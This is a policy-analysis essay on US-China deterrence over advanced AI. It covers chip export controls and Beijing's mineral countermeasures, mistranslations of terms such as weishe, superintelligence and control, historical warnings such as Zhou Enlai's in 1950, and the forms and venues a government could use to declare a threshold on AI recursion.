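The administration was also divided. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and much of the National Security Council staff had supported broader limits on China, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted a softer approach, according to a New York Times report summarized in IANS's *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump's China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (2026). Some advocates of a tougher policy feared that Trump would trade the new rule away in Shenzhen. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed earlier restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). A Chinese official following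 this could not tell whether the rule reflected a settled fear, a bargaining position or embarrassment over Nvidia.

The bureau was unusually explicit in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent was also leading the talks with Beijing on AI incidents, so Chinese officials were hearing an offer to prevent misunderstandings from the same department that had just restricted their companies' computing power.

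On 17 November, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and promised "necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry went further that evening, saying China would take countermeasures if Washington insisted "on going its own way", as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported. Because the rule was already public, this conditional threat was an attempt at compellence. The ministry did not specify the countermeasures or what would count as insisting.

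The rule took effect two days later. On 24 November, Beijing extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, three days before the suspension was due to end. It could have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said in The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) that Beijing was showing "some patience" while Washington decided what it wanted. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University thought China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the trade truce while retaining a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington's next move went further. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought the early announcement could have been a message to Trump, who had just lobbied Nvidia to bring Huang back.

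All three readings are plausible, and the threat was vague enough that Beijing could wait without clearly breaking its word. But American officials who had prepared for retaliation saw Beijing issue a warning and then not follow through, at least for the first week.

### Containment or a limit on dangerous work

Chinese officials have described the controls in much the same way since 2022. The foreign ministry responded to the first rule by accusing Washington of protecting its technological hegemony. In March 2023 Xi said that Western countries led by the United States were containing, encircling and suppressing China. In his November 2026 statement, Guo accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries. In these statements, none of them described the controls as a warning against one dangerous kind of AI research.

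The commerce ministry promised to defend China's "sovereignty, security and development interests", a stock phrase that puts development beside sovereignty. A 2011 Chinese white paper had already included the basic conditions for sustained economic and social development among the country's core interests. Zhou similarly said the response would depend on the effect on Chinese interests, especially those of Chinese companies. This is a commercial test that has little to do with how dangerous a model is.

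American officials have tried to correct this reading. In April 2023, Sullivan said that the controls were narrow and not the "technology blockade" Beijing alleged. The exemption for recommendation systems and the licensing of H200s support his claim. But he had also called for the largest possible lead, and the November rule is meant to hinder Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips, whatever the models are for. Other measures have little to do with chips. In October 2026, the United States ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and China's commerce ministry objected that Chinese companies provide safe and reliable services (China Economic Net, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

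Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives some support to the Chinese view. It describes the Biden policy as containment, driven partly by a belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence would dominate permanently. Several of Trump's advisers reject that forecast and would sell more chips so that the world depends on American technology. A Chinese planner could conclude that both administrations want to stay on top and disagree only about how. Transformer also reports a conversation in Shanghai in 2025, just after the White House published an AI plan that opened with a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said the phrase made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

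This reading weakens any later assurance. Suppose Washington threatened to sabotage a Chinese recursion and promised to leave other research alone. If Chinese officials expect Washington to keep tightening controls whatever they do, the value to them of stopping might fall from 20, as in the earlier example, to 5. The willingness to attack required to deter them would then rise from 0.74 to 0.88. This would happen even if they expected no attack after stopping, because they would still expect no relief from the controls.

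Nvidia twice designed chips to fit just under the US export limits, and Washington twice restricted those chips as well. This made sense for the United States because the chips were still very useful for AI, but it gave Chinese buyers reason to expect that Washington might lower a limit even if they stayed under it.

### Rare earths as a reply

China has leverage in minerals and has often used it soon after an American measure. It banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, a day after the Biden administration widened its chip controls. In October 2025, it announced its broadest controls yet on rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and missiles, nine days after Washington published a rule extending restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. This timing made the connection much clearer than it was for the American rule of November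 2026.

The October controls covered some foreign products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) compares this method of reaching foreign products to long-standing American controls on semiconductors. The Chinese controls also required individual review of exports for making the most advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses. Beijing was showing that it could restrict the semiconductor industry too, by limiting the supply of materials.

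Each government suspended its measure for a year in November 2025. Stan describes an unwritten bargain in which Washington refrains from new technology curbs and China keeps exporting minerals. This bargain is closer to a deterrent threat than the chip rules, because each side has some idea of what would end the other's restraint. But since nobody published the terms, Beijing could say in November 2026 that the new rule broke the leaders' understanding, and Washington could treat the same rule as enforcement of existing restrictions.

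China has now extended both of its suspensions to 10 January 2027, a few weeks after Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Florida. The expiry date is an implicit threat, since the controls return if Beijing does nothing. The truce is also only partial, because China still requires licences for seven rare earths that it restricted in April 2025. American imports of the covered materials fell from an average of 76.8 tonnes a month before those restrictions to 19.3 tonnes between November 2025 and September 2026, according to Center for Strategic and International Studies figures reported by IANS. American officials cannot easily tell how much of the fall is due to deliberate pressure and how much to slow paperwork.

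### The oil embargo of 1941

Economic restrictions can be more dangerous if the target sees them as a threat to its survival. In July 1941 Japan moved troops into southern Indochina, within reach of the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japanese assets, so Japan, which bought most of its oil from the United States, needed American permission to pay for it. Roosevelt understood the risk, because two days before the freeze he had said publicly that cutting off the oil a year earlier would have driven Japan into the East Indies and started a war.

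Roosevelt may not have meant to cut off Japan's oil completely this time either. Irvine Anderson and Jonathan Utley have argued that officials, above all Dean Acheson at the State Department, turned a flexible freeze into a total embargo by never releasing the money. Waldo Heinrichs thinks Roosevelt acted more deliberately, to keep Japan from attacking the Soviet Union while Germany was invading it. In either case, the Japanese government had to respond to the loss of oil. Its navy had reserves for perhaps two years and warned that Japan would grow weaker with every month it waited. In early September, the leadership resolved to prepare for war if diplomacy had not succeeded by early October.

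Historians also disagree about how much the embargo explains the war. Michael Barnhart traces the war to the Japanese army's much older search for economic self-sufficiency, and Eri Hotta stresses leaders who doubted they could win but would not say so. Sagan's 1988 article describes a long and painful debate in Tokyo over two bad choices. The embargo gave Japan's leadership a deadline, but Japan was already an aggressor, fighting a war of conquest in China.

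Tokyo also could not be sure whether leaving Indochina would end the oil embargo or whether Washington would insist on a withdrawal from China as well. Secretary of State Cordell Hull asked for both on 26 November, when the Japanese carriers had already sailed for Hawaii. Historians still argue over whether he meant China to include Manchuria.

Chips differ from oil in ways that should make a similar reaction less likely. A data centre can use the same chips for years, while a navy has to keep replacing the oil it burns. China also makes its own chips and has been turning American ones away, which a country in Japan's position would not have done with oil. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved imports on a large scale. Together, those chips have more than seven times the computing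 capacity of Horinger. Bessent also noted a "paucity of orders" for the H200, according to AsiaOne, and attributed it to China's wish to build its own chip industry.

The danger would grow if Chinese leaders believed that an American superintelligence was close and would leave them powerless. A chip shortage would then set a deadline, much as the oil shortage did. Transformer finds little sign of that belief in Chinese policy, which mostly treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity.

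### Denial without a message

A defender of the controls could say that reading them as signals to China misses their purpose, which is to deny it chips. A Chinese company that cannot get the chips trains a smaller model, whether or not Beijing understands the reason for the controls, so Washington needs neither a credible threat nor a convincing assurance. On this view, the numbers are instructions to exporters. Officials set the 2022 limit at 4,800 to cover the A100, which scored 4,992, and a Chinese strategist would learn nothing from that figure about which AI Washington considers dangerous.

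This is probably a fair account of how officials chose most of the numbers. It also fits the fact that Washington has not offered to lift the controls if China gives up some line of research. Economic coercion normally includes a demand, and the political scientist Daniel Drezner has argued that it often succeeds before anyone imposes sanctions. Washington mostly imposed the chip limits without first asking China for anything, which suggests that it wanted to withhold the chips rather than bargain over them.

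But denying China computing power would make its opinion irrelevant only if the denial were fairly complete, and it isn't. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. Even if the rule stops most of that, more than half of the forecast computing power would remain. China's leaders would still have choices to make about AI projects, and they would base them partly on what they think Washington wants.

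Washington cannot stop Beijing from reading a message into export controls, even if it intends none. If Washington later declared a threshold on recursion, Chinese officials would compare it with four years of chip limits and might well see it as another attempt to keep China behind. Washington could make that less likely by stating which controls it would relax if China accepted the threshold. It has not attached such an offer to any of the chip rules, and officials who want the largest possible lead would have good reason to oppose one.

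## Where American and Chinese deterrence language fails to match

If Washington declared a threshold on recursion, many Chinese officials would read it in translation, where the word "deterrence" would cause problems. The usual Chinese term, *weishe*, combines a character for power with one for frightening someone.

### Weishe

In *Science of Military Strategy* (2020), a textbook for senior officers, the National Defense University of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) gives *weishe* two functions. One is to stop an opponent from doing something, and the other is to coerce it into doing something. The textbook describes both as making the opponent submit. Schelling treated the second function separately and called it compellence. The analyst Dean Cheng contrasts Schelling's usage with the PLA's encyclopedia, which defines a *weishe* strategy as displaying or threatening military power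 "in order to compel an opponent to submit". *Understanding Weishe* (Rice, 2025) concludes that the right English word may be deterrence, compellence or coercion, depending on the context.

If Washington announced that it meant "to deter a Chinese intelligence recursion", the English would imply that China would be safe as long as it didn't start one. If "deter" were translated as *weishe*, a Chinese reader could take the statement to mean that the United States intends to frighten China into obedience, with no obvious point at which the pressure would end. The textbook encourages that reading by teaching officers that American deterrence serves hegemony while China's is defensive.

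*Shezhi*, to stop someone by deterring them, is narrower than *ezhi*, "to curb", and probably safer for a translator to use. The textbook uses *ezhi* for preventing wars, but Xi also used it in 2023 when he accused Western countries of containing China.

The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If Beijing said it would strengthen its *weishe* against "AI hegemony", American translators would probably write "deterrence", and officials might expect China to respond only if the United States took some new step. But Beijing might be demanding that American companies shut down something they already run.

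The two countries also differ over which acts count as deterrence. The textbook lists eight methods of *weishe*, starting with creating an atmosphere of war and displaying advanced weapons. Later methods include attacks on an enemy's command and warning systems and, last, small "cautionary" strikes meant to show resolve. The textbook recommends aiming these strikes at a few fairly isolated military or political targets that can be hit without harming civilians. A commercial data centre is not a military or political target, but one built far from any city, as Hendrycks and colleagues advise, would meet the other criteria. A Chinese officer might regard a strike on it as an attempt to prevent a war, while most Americans would think that deterrence had failed and the war had begun.

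This difference is easy to exaggerate. According to the textbook, as in Western theory, deterrence depends on strength, determination and communication. Hendrycks and Khoja define deterrence almost as broadly as the PLA defines *weishe*, and they too would use limited attacks as signals. An American official who learned deterrence from Schelling would be more likely to misread a Chinese threat than one who knew MAIM well.

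### Graded warnings

Chinese governments have a fairly stable set of phrases for warning that they may use force. In *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, a study for the US National Defense University, Godwin and Miller (2013) rank both the phrases and the people and institutions that use them. Among official protests, a comment at a foreign ministry press briefing ranks lowest and a statement in the name of the government ranks highest. In the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, an editorial outranks an article signed "commentator", and most other articles are not written on the leadership's behalf.

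In its mildest warnings, China accuses the other side of "playing with fire". In stronger ones, it says that it "cannot stand idly by", and then that its "forbearance has limits". In one of the strongest, it tells the other side not to complain later that it wasn't clearly warned. China used much of this vocabulary before it attacked Vietnam in 1979.

| Date | Source | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November 1978 | Foreign ministry protest | Vietnam should not mistake restraint for weakness |
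| 10 November | *People's Daily* editorial | "How far will you go?" |
| 13 December | Foreign ministry protest | China's forbearance has a limit |
| 25 December | *People's Daily* editorial | Vietnam will "meet the punishment it deserves" |
| 17 February 1979 | Government statement | China is "forced to counterattack" |

Godwin and Miller found warnings of this kind before all four of China's main uses of force: Korea in 1950, India in 1962, the Soviet border in 1969 and Vietnam in 1979. They also found them in five crises that did not lead to a Chinese offensive. Four were over Taiwan, between 1991 and 2004, and the fifth was the American build-up in Vietnam from 1965 to 1968, when China stayed out of the ground war but its anti-aircraft troops fired on American planes.

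Force followed in four of the nine cases. The true share is probably lower, because Godwin and Miller chose serious crises and Chinese writers also use the phrases in lesser quarrels. In May 2019, during a dispute over tariffs and rare earths, a signed commentary in the *People's Daily* told Washington not to say that China had failed to warn it. Beijing did not cut off the supply of rare earths. In July 2022 Xi himself warned Biden about playing with fire over Taiwan, and large military exercises followed, but no war. An analyst has to weigh both the phrase and the speaker, and even then the warning shows that Beijing is considering force, not that it has decided to use it.

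No warning about AI has come near the top of either ranking. The ministry spokesmen who answered the November 2026 chip rule used none of the military phrases. If Beijing wanted to threaten force over a recursion, its usual method might be slow. In the Vietnamese case, 102 days passed between the first of these warnings and the attack. China can move faster, as in January 1974, when it threatened South Vietnam and seized islands from it within the month. The phrases also express Beijing's anger more clearly than what the other side must stop doing. Vietnam knew where its border was, but an American laboratory would need to know which research had caused the offence.

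Two other Chinese terms cause confusion. *Hongxian*, "red line", is a limit the other side must not cross. *Dixian*, literally "bottom line", is the minimum the speaker will not give up, while in English a bottom line is often the main point. A Chinese negotiator who says that export controls have touched China's *dixian* may mean that China will concede nothing more, without announcing any retaliation.

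Chinese officials do not always distinguish "bottom lines" from "red lines". In 2021 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, gave an American visitor three "bottom lines", including that Washington must not obstruct China's development. In November 2024, at the meeting that produced the agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, Xi gave Biden four "red lines", including China's right to development. Americans expect a red line to specify an act and imply a response, but here Xi specified only a subject, development. Chip controls might already have crossed that line, or perhaps nothing short of a blockade would.

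### Zhou Enlai's warning, October 1950

The best-known failure of a Chinese warning came in the Korean War. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. By late September, American-led forces under General Douglas MacArthur had driven the North's army back toward the 38th parallel, the old dividing line. On 27 September, President Truman authorized MacArthur to cross it.

China's premier and foreign minister, Zhou Enlai, began with a public warning that China would not stand idle "should imperialism wantonly invade the territory of its neighbour", as the China Mail's *S. Koreans Cross 38th Parallel* (1950) reported in Hong Kong on 2 October. By then, South Korean troops had already crossed the parallel. Washington had no embassy in Beijing, so that night Zhou called in the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar.

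According to the Chinese record, the Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950), Zhou said that if American troops crossed the parallel, China could not sit by, and added *women yao guan*. *Guan* is an everyday verb for taking charge of something, minding it or interfering in it, so the phrase means roughly "we will see to it". Zhou also called for an immediate end to the fighting and the withdrawal of foreign troops. Panikkar pointed out that the Americans might cross within 12 hours, while his government would need about 18 to receive his telegram and act. Zhou replied that this was the Americans' business.

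Zhou's threat became more explicit on its way through Delhi and London. On 5 October Webb (1950), in *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*, told American embassies that China would send troops to defend North Korea if American forces crossed the 38th parallel, but not if only South Koreans did. The Chinese record mentions neither the troops nor the exception. Panikkar's memoirs do include the exception, so Zhou may have said more than the editors of his papers printed, or Panikkar may have filled in what he took Zhou to mean. Either way, the message that reached Washington clearly stated a trigger and a response, and included an assurance of sorts.

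*(Mis)interpreting Threats* (Ovodenko, 2007) uses archival records to trace why American officials did not believe Zhou's warning. Many thought Moscow controlled Beijing and did not want a wider war. The CIA considered India biased and thought China knew how heavily it would suffer. Secretary of State Dean Acheson had concluded in late September that a Chinese attack would be "sheer madness", because he believed he had assured Beijing that the United States meant it no harm. The ambassador in Moscow called the warning a ploy. Panikkar also had a poor reputation, and his critics nicknamed him "Panicky Panikkar", according to Indian History Collective's *Panikkar’s 1950 Ordeal*.

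Some officials disagreed. The State Department's Office of Chinese Affairs wrote that Zhou's threat "cannot safely be regarded as a bluff." U. Alexis Johnson, who worked on north-east Asia, thought it probably was a bluff but suggested sending only South Korean troops north, which would have stayed within the exception in Zhou's warning. By then the order to cross was almost a week old, so heeding the warning would have meant reversing it. American troops began crossing on 7 October. On 15 October MacArthur told Truman that China could get no more than 60,000 men into Korea, and that they would be slaughtered. Chinese divisions began entering Korea in force four days later, and by late November about 300,000 Chinese soldiers were there.

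The sceptics in Washington had some grounds for doubt, because Zhou had threatened a war that his colleagues had not yet agreed to fight. commonprogram.science's *1950 Meetings* records "great disagreement" among Politburo members when they met on 4 October, the day after the warning. Soviet archives show that Mao had just told Stalin that China would hold back for the time being. Even a perfect interpreter therefore could not have told the Americans what China would do.

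### "Super intelligence" and AI

On 25 September 2026 the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. The White House called the new talks a Super Intelligence Dialogue, while China's State Council called them an AI dialogue.

Asked about this the next day, China's foreign ministry said it attached importance to the American position and "respects the U.S. formulation", according to *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The spokesperson still used "artificial intelligence" in the same statement. Respecting a formulation does not mean adopting it, so the two governments seem to have disagreed about whether they had agreed on a term.

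The difference would be harmless in a press release but not in a threat. Suppose Washington declared, "The United States will not tolerate a Chinese super intelligence outside human control." In the older sense of the word, no such system exists, so Chinese companies could carry on as before. In the administration's new sense, the sentence covers every AI product in China. The Russian state outlet Sputnik translated the White House term as *chaoji zhineng* in *白宮：中美兩國元首同意將相關新興技術稱為“超級智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026). This is also the Chinese title of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, so a Chinese reader who knew the book would take the threat in the older sense. A colleague who followed the White House's change of term would take it in the new one, and both could cite published texts to support their reading.

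The incident channel has the same problem. If an "SI incident" requires a superintelligence, nobody has anything to report yet, but if it means any AI failure, officials will have a great many reports to handle.

Other terms that a threshold might need do not match neatly either.

| English term | Usual Chinese term | What else the Chinese can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence | *tongyong rengong zhineng* | General-purpose AI, such as an ordinary chatbot |
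| Superintelligence | *chaoji zhineng* | All AI, if it translates the new American usage |
| Loss of control | *shikong* | Any situation that gets out of hand, such as a skidding car |
| Human control | *kongzhi* or *guankong* | With *guankong*, management or regulation |

In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. An American who translated this as "artificial general intelligence" could report that China's leaders had joined a race to human-level AI, when they may only have wanted better general-purpose systems such as chatbots.

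The words for control matter more, because both governments have said that people must keep it. The Chinese text of the 2024 nuclear agreement used *kongzhi*, which is close in meaning to the English "control". In Washington in September 2026, Xi spoke of human *guankong* over AI technology, according to Sputnik. *Guankong* contains the same *guan* that Zhou used in 1950. Officials use *guankong* for managing borders, epidemics and disagreements. A government could claim to exercise it by licensing companies, even if no person approved a particular system's actions. An American laboratory that let AI systems train their successors might therefore meet a requirement for *guankong* but not one for *kongzhi*.

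Chinese experts have also described control as an ability that people keep but need not use. On intelligent weapons, the Chinese half of a glossary published by CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, states that people "should retain the necessary capability to intervene". A stop button would meet that standard, but not a threshold that required a person to approve each training run beforehand.

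### Glossaries and bilingual texts

American and Chinese scientists faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. In 2008 a committee of the US National Academies and a group of Chinese arms control scientists published a glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms in both languages. It gave experts and interpreters a common reference, but it couldn't ensure that the two governments would talk. In July 2024 Beijing suspended official arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan rather than a disagreement over definitions.

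The AI equivalent, the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue's *glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), consists of two parallel lists, one by American experts and one by Chinese experts. This design is sensible for rivals because negotiators can compare the definitions and see disagreements that a single agreed definition could hide behind a vague word.

The work is slow, though. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the experts exchanged 20 terms for AI risks and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025). Brookings added nine terms to its glossary that March and one more in January 2026. The participants are also unofficial, and neither government has to use their definitions. The American government changed its basic term for the field two years after the first edition.

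Governments could negotiate a text in both languages and give the two versions equal force, but the versions might still not match. In the communiqué that established diplomatic relations in 1979, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese version uses *chengren*, which is closer to "recognizes". The State Department told the Senate that it considered the English text binding, and the two governments have tolerated the difference ever since.

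Such gaps can even be useful. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane, and the Chinese pilot died. The American ambassador wrote that his country was "very sorry". Chinese media rendered this as a deep apology, which Washington denied making, and China released the American crew. Both governments could tell their publics what they wanted to hear. That ambiguity helps to end a crisis, but both sides have to understand a threshold the same way before a crisis begins.

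When making a threat, a government would do better to avoid the disputed nouns. Its declaration does not need "deterrence", "superintelligence" or "control" if it describes an act, such as starting a training run that no named person has approved. The government could also write its own Chinese or English version instead of leaving that to the rival's translators, then have someone who has never seen the original translate it back. If "deter" comes back as "coerce", the government can fix the wording before issuing the declaration.

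### Interests and words

Language may still be a minor problem. In 1950 China's warning reached Washington in a stronger form than the Chinese record shows, and American leaders rejected it because of what they believed about Chinese interests. India did much the same in 1962. Three months before China attacked, a senior Chinese official told an Indian diplomat that China would take military action unless Indian troops stopped advancing, according to documents described by The Hindu. India kept advancing, although the warning left little room for misinterpretation.

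The Vietnam War also supports the sceptics. In 1965 Chinese leaders again sent private warnings through third countries, in language much like Zhou's 15 years earlier. This time American officials remembered Korea and took the warnings seriously, and the United States never invaded North Vietnam. The officials may also have had little wish to invade, so the warnings may be only part of the reason.

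On this view, a better glossary would do little to settle disputes over AI. If Washington wants the largest possible lead and Beijing regards development as a red line, each can understand the other and still refuse to give way. An apparent misunderstanding may also be deliberate, as the Soviet refusal to define a heavy missile probably was.

The sceptics are right about why most of these warnings failed, but the past warnings concerned thresholds that both sides could identify, which would not be true of an AI threshold. In the earlier example, American officials would stop a recursion if they put the probability that China was willing to attack at about 0.74 or higher. If they understood every word of a Chinese warning but put the probability at 0.4, they would carry on, and a better translation would not change that. They would also carry on at 0.95 if they thought the warning concerned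 a superintelligence that nobody had built yet. That misunderstanding could hardly have happened in 1950, because the 38th parallel was already marked on maps.

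## The form and venue of a first declaration

Governments have declared thresholds in new fields twice in recent decades, first for attacks on computer networks and then for attacks on satellites. Both times they declared them only after years of incidents, and in vague wording.

### Cyberspace and outer space

In May 2011 the Obama administration published its *International Strategy for Cyberspace*, which said that, when warranted, the United States would "respond to hostile acts in cyberspace as we would to any other threat". It reserved the right to use diplomatic, informational, military and economic means, and promised to try other options before force whenever it could. It did not define a hostile act, although foreign spies had got malicious software into the Pentagon's classified networks in 2008, and Google had disclosed an intrusion that it traced to China in January 2010. About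 two weeks after the strategy came out, an unnamed military official made a much more specific threat than the White House had, telling the *Wall Street Journal* that if an enemy shut down the American power grid, the Pentagon might put a missile down one of the enemy's smokestacks.

In 2007 attackers knocked Estonian banks, ministries and newspapers offline during a dispute with Russia, and Estonia's defence minister complained that NATO did not clearly regard such attacks as military action. NATO leaders did not settle the question until September 2014, six months after Russia annexed Crimea, when they declared that a cyberattack "could be as harmful to modern societies as a conventional attack" and could therefore lead them to invoke Article 5, the treaty clause on collective defence. They said they would decide when to invoke it "on a case-by-case basis".

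In June 2021 NATO's leaders used nearly the same words for attacks "to, from, or within space". China had destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in 2007, and Russia had tested anti-satellite weapons several times in 2020. Five months after the statement, Russia blew up a satellite in the test that led to the American moratorium. NATO's wording did not cover the test because the satellite was Russia's own.

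A harder test came on 24 February 2022, when Russia's hackers disabled thousands of modems on Viasat's satellite network about an hour before the invasion of Ukraine. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of some 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, a NATO member, but the allies did not invoke Article 5. That July, Iranian hackers crippled government services in Albania, another member, whose prime minister considered asking the allies to invoke Article 5 but decided against it. Rivals have kept attacking below the level of open war, and nobody can show that the declarations prevented anything worse.

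An AI declaration could easily copy this format, but it would work less well because a laboratory could not tell from "case by case" where its research had to stop. Both NATO statements also concern attacks on members, so the allies could rely on the law of self-defence, but a state that threatens a rival for building something cannot easily rely on it.

NATO's 2014 wording may already protect some AI projects. If China disabled a data centre in Virginia to stop an intelligence recursion, the United States could ask its allies to treat the sabotage as a cyberattack under Article 5.

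### Seven forms

| Form | Whom it binds | How a government withdraws it | How a rival would probably read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's speech | The leader, while in office | By giving another speech | Possibly as meant for voters, unless officials repeat the wording |
| National strategy or posture review | The departments that cleared it | By publishing a new one, often after an election | As a settled view, blurred by compromise |
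| Chinese white paper or foreign ministry statement | The party and state, though a spokesperson's answer binds them less | By leaving the phrase out next time | By the rank of the speaker and any change of wording |
| Statute | The executive, until the legislature changes the law | By a new vote | As durable, with close attention to any exceptions |
| Private letter | The sender, in the rival's eyes | By silence or denial | As definitely meant for the rival |
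| Joint communiqué | Both governments | By repudiating it, at some cost to relations | As a limit both accept, probably a modest one |
| Alliance statement | Every member, politically | By getting all members to agree on new words | As broad support for a slow decision |

A government can withdraw a statement by leaving it out of a later document, but an omission can also alarm a rival by accident. China's 2013 defence white paper left out its usual pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. An American analyst asked in the *New York Times* whether Beijing was changing its policy, and Chinese officials had to explain that it was not. Once a government has put a threshold in one strategy document, rivals will look for it in the next.

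Statutes sound firmer than they are. China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 provides that the state "shall" use non-peaceful means if Taiwan secedes or if the possibilities for peaceful reunification are "completely exhausted", but China's leaders can decide when that second condition is met. In the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, the US Congress called any use of force against Taiwan a matter of "grave concern" without requiring the president to fight. An AI statute would probably contain similar escape clauses. It would also take months of open debate, in which legislators might describe the threat in conflicting ways.

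A private message can be much more precise. In Geneva in June 2021, President Biden gave Putin a list of 16 kinds of American infrastructure that he said should be off limits to cyberattack. Biden then told reporters about the list, so the warning was only partly private. Within three weeks, criminals thought to be based in Russia attacked the software company Kaseya and, through it, up to 1,500 businesses. Biden called Putin and said he expected Moscow to act against such groups even if it did not direct them. A warning about AI companies would face the same problem of holding a government responsible for private conduct.

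Joint communiqués usually contain only what neither side minds giving up. In January 2022 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats. Kreps and colleagues doubt that traditional arms control suits artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all. One alternative they raise is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

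Washington's best option is probably to declare the threshold in a sentence of a national strategy and explain it in a private letter. The strategy would show that the departments agreed, and the letter could give the detail that a laboratory needs. Beijing could get a similar effect from a statement in the name of the Chinese government, the form it used for its nuclear pledge in 1964.

### Venues

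The dialogue between the United States and China includes the right participants and few others. CBS News reported that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued its new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. Officials could use such a group to ask what a warning means, but it is a poor place to announce a threat because the other side might respond by ending the talks.

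The G20 meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) lists "Supporting super intelligence" among the summit's themes, so the United States, as host, is unlikely to want a text about limits. In September a White House official said the United States would ask members not to create new institutions to govern AI. Canada signalled it would argue for more attention to safety, according to The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026). The Next Web points out that the G20 cannot compel anyone, but that governments cite its agreed language at home and find it harder to undo than a speech.

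The G20 summit in Miami may matter more for a side meeting between Trump and Xi than for its formal agenda. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, cites sources who said that Washington had hollowed out the agenda and saw the summit mainly as a place for the two leaders to meet. Trump has said that Xi will come, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (5 December 2026).

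Starting with two countries and then using the G20 has a precedent. In September 2015, while Washington was preparing sanctions over Chinese hacking, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by computer to help its companies. Two months later the G20 adopted much the same rule, which extended it to other countries, but did nothing to enforce it. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions, though the fall had begun before the Obama-Xi agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking that agreement.

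The United Nations has the widest membership, and a state that had used force would have to justify itself there. It is a better place to state a general principle or present evidence than to make a threat. The United States and China can each veto any Security Council resolution, and General Assembly resolutions on such matters do not bind members. A new treaty would take years. The former British minister Darren Jones wrote to the UN secretary-general and others to ask for one after two AI researchers left their companies with public warnings, as AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports.

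NATO would be a suitable venue for a declaration protecting its members' AI from theft or sabotage. A threat against Chinese research would need the consent of all 32 members, some of which trade heavily with China, and would go beyond the alliance's usual work of defending its members' territory.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain has proposed the most ambitious text. Prime Minister Andy Burnham first offered Britain as an honest broker for a global AI agreement in September 2026 (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact".

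Burnham's immediate reason was a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The institute was highly uncertain, but believed that on the present course AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham added that Britain's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript.

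In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham sets out four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check developers' work, and Burnham told the committee that these experts might be based in the laboratories. AI must also serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

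Burnham spoke of drawing "a line in the sand" and named AI that builds itself without human control as the danger, which is close to the recursion threshold that Hendrycks and Khoja proposed. But the compact lacks the response that the five-part test calls for, because he did not say what would happen to a country that crossed the line, so it is an invitation to negotiate. Burnham also borrowed Trump's word "guardrails" so that, he said, everyone would be "talking the same language".

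The compact could still help a later deterrent declaration. If the G20 agreed on what it means for a person to be able to step in, a government could use that definition as a trigger. Independent experts inside laboratories could provide some of the evidence.

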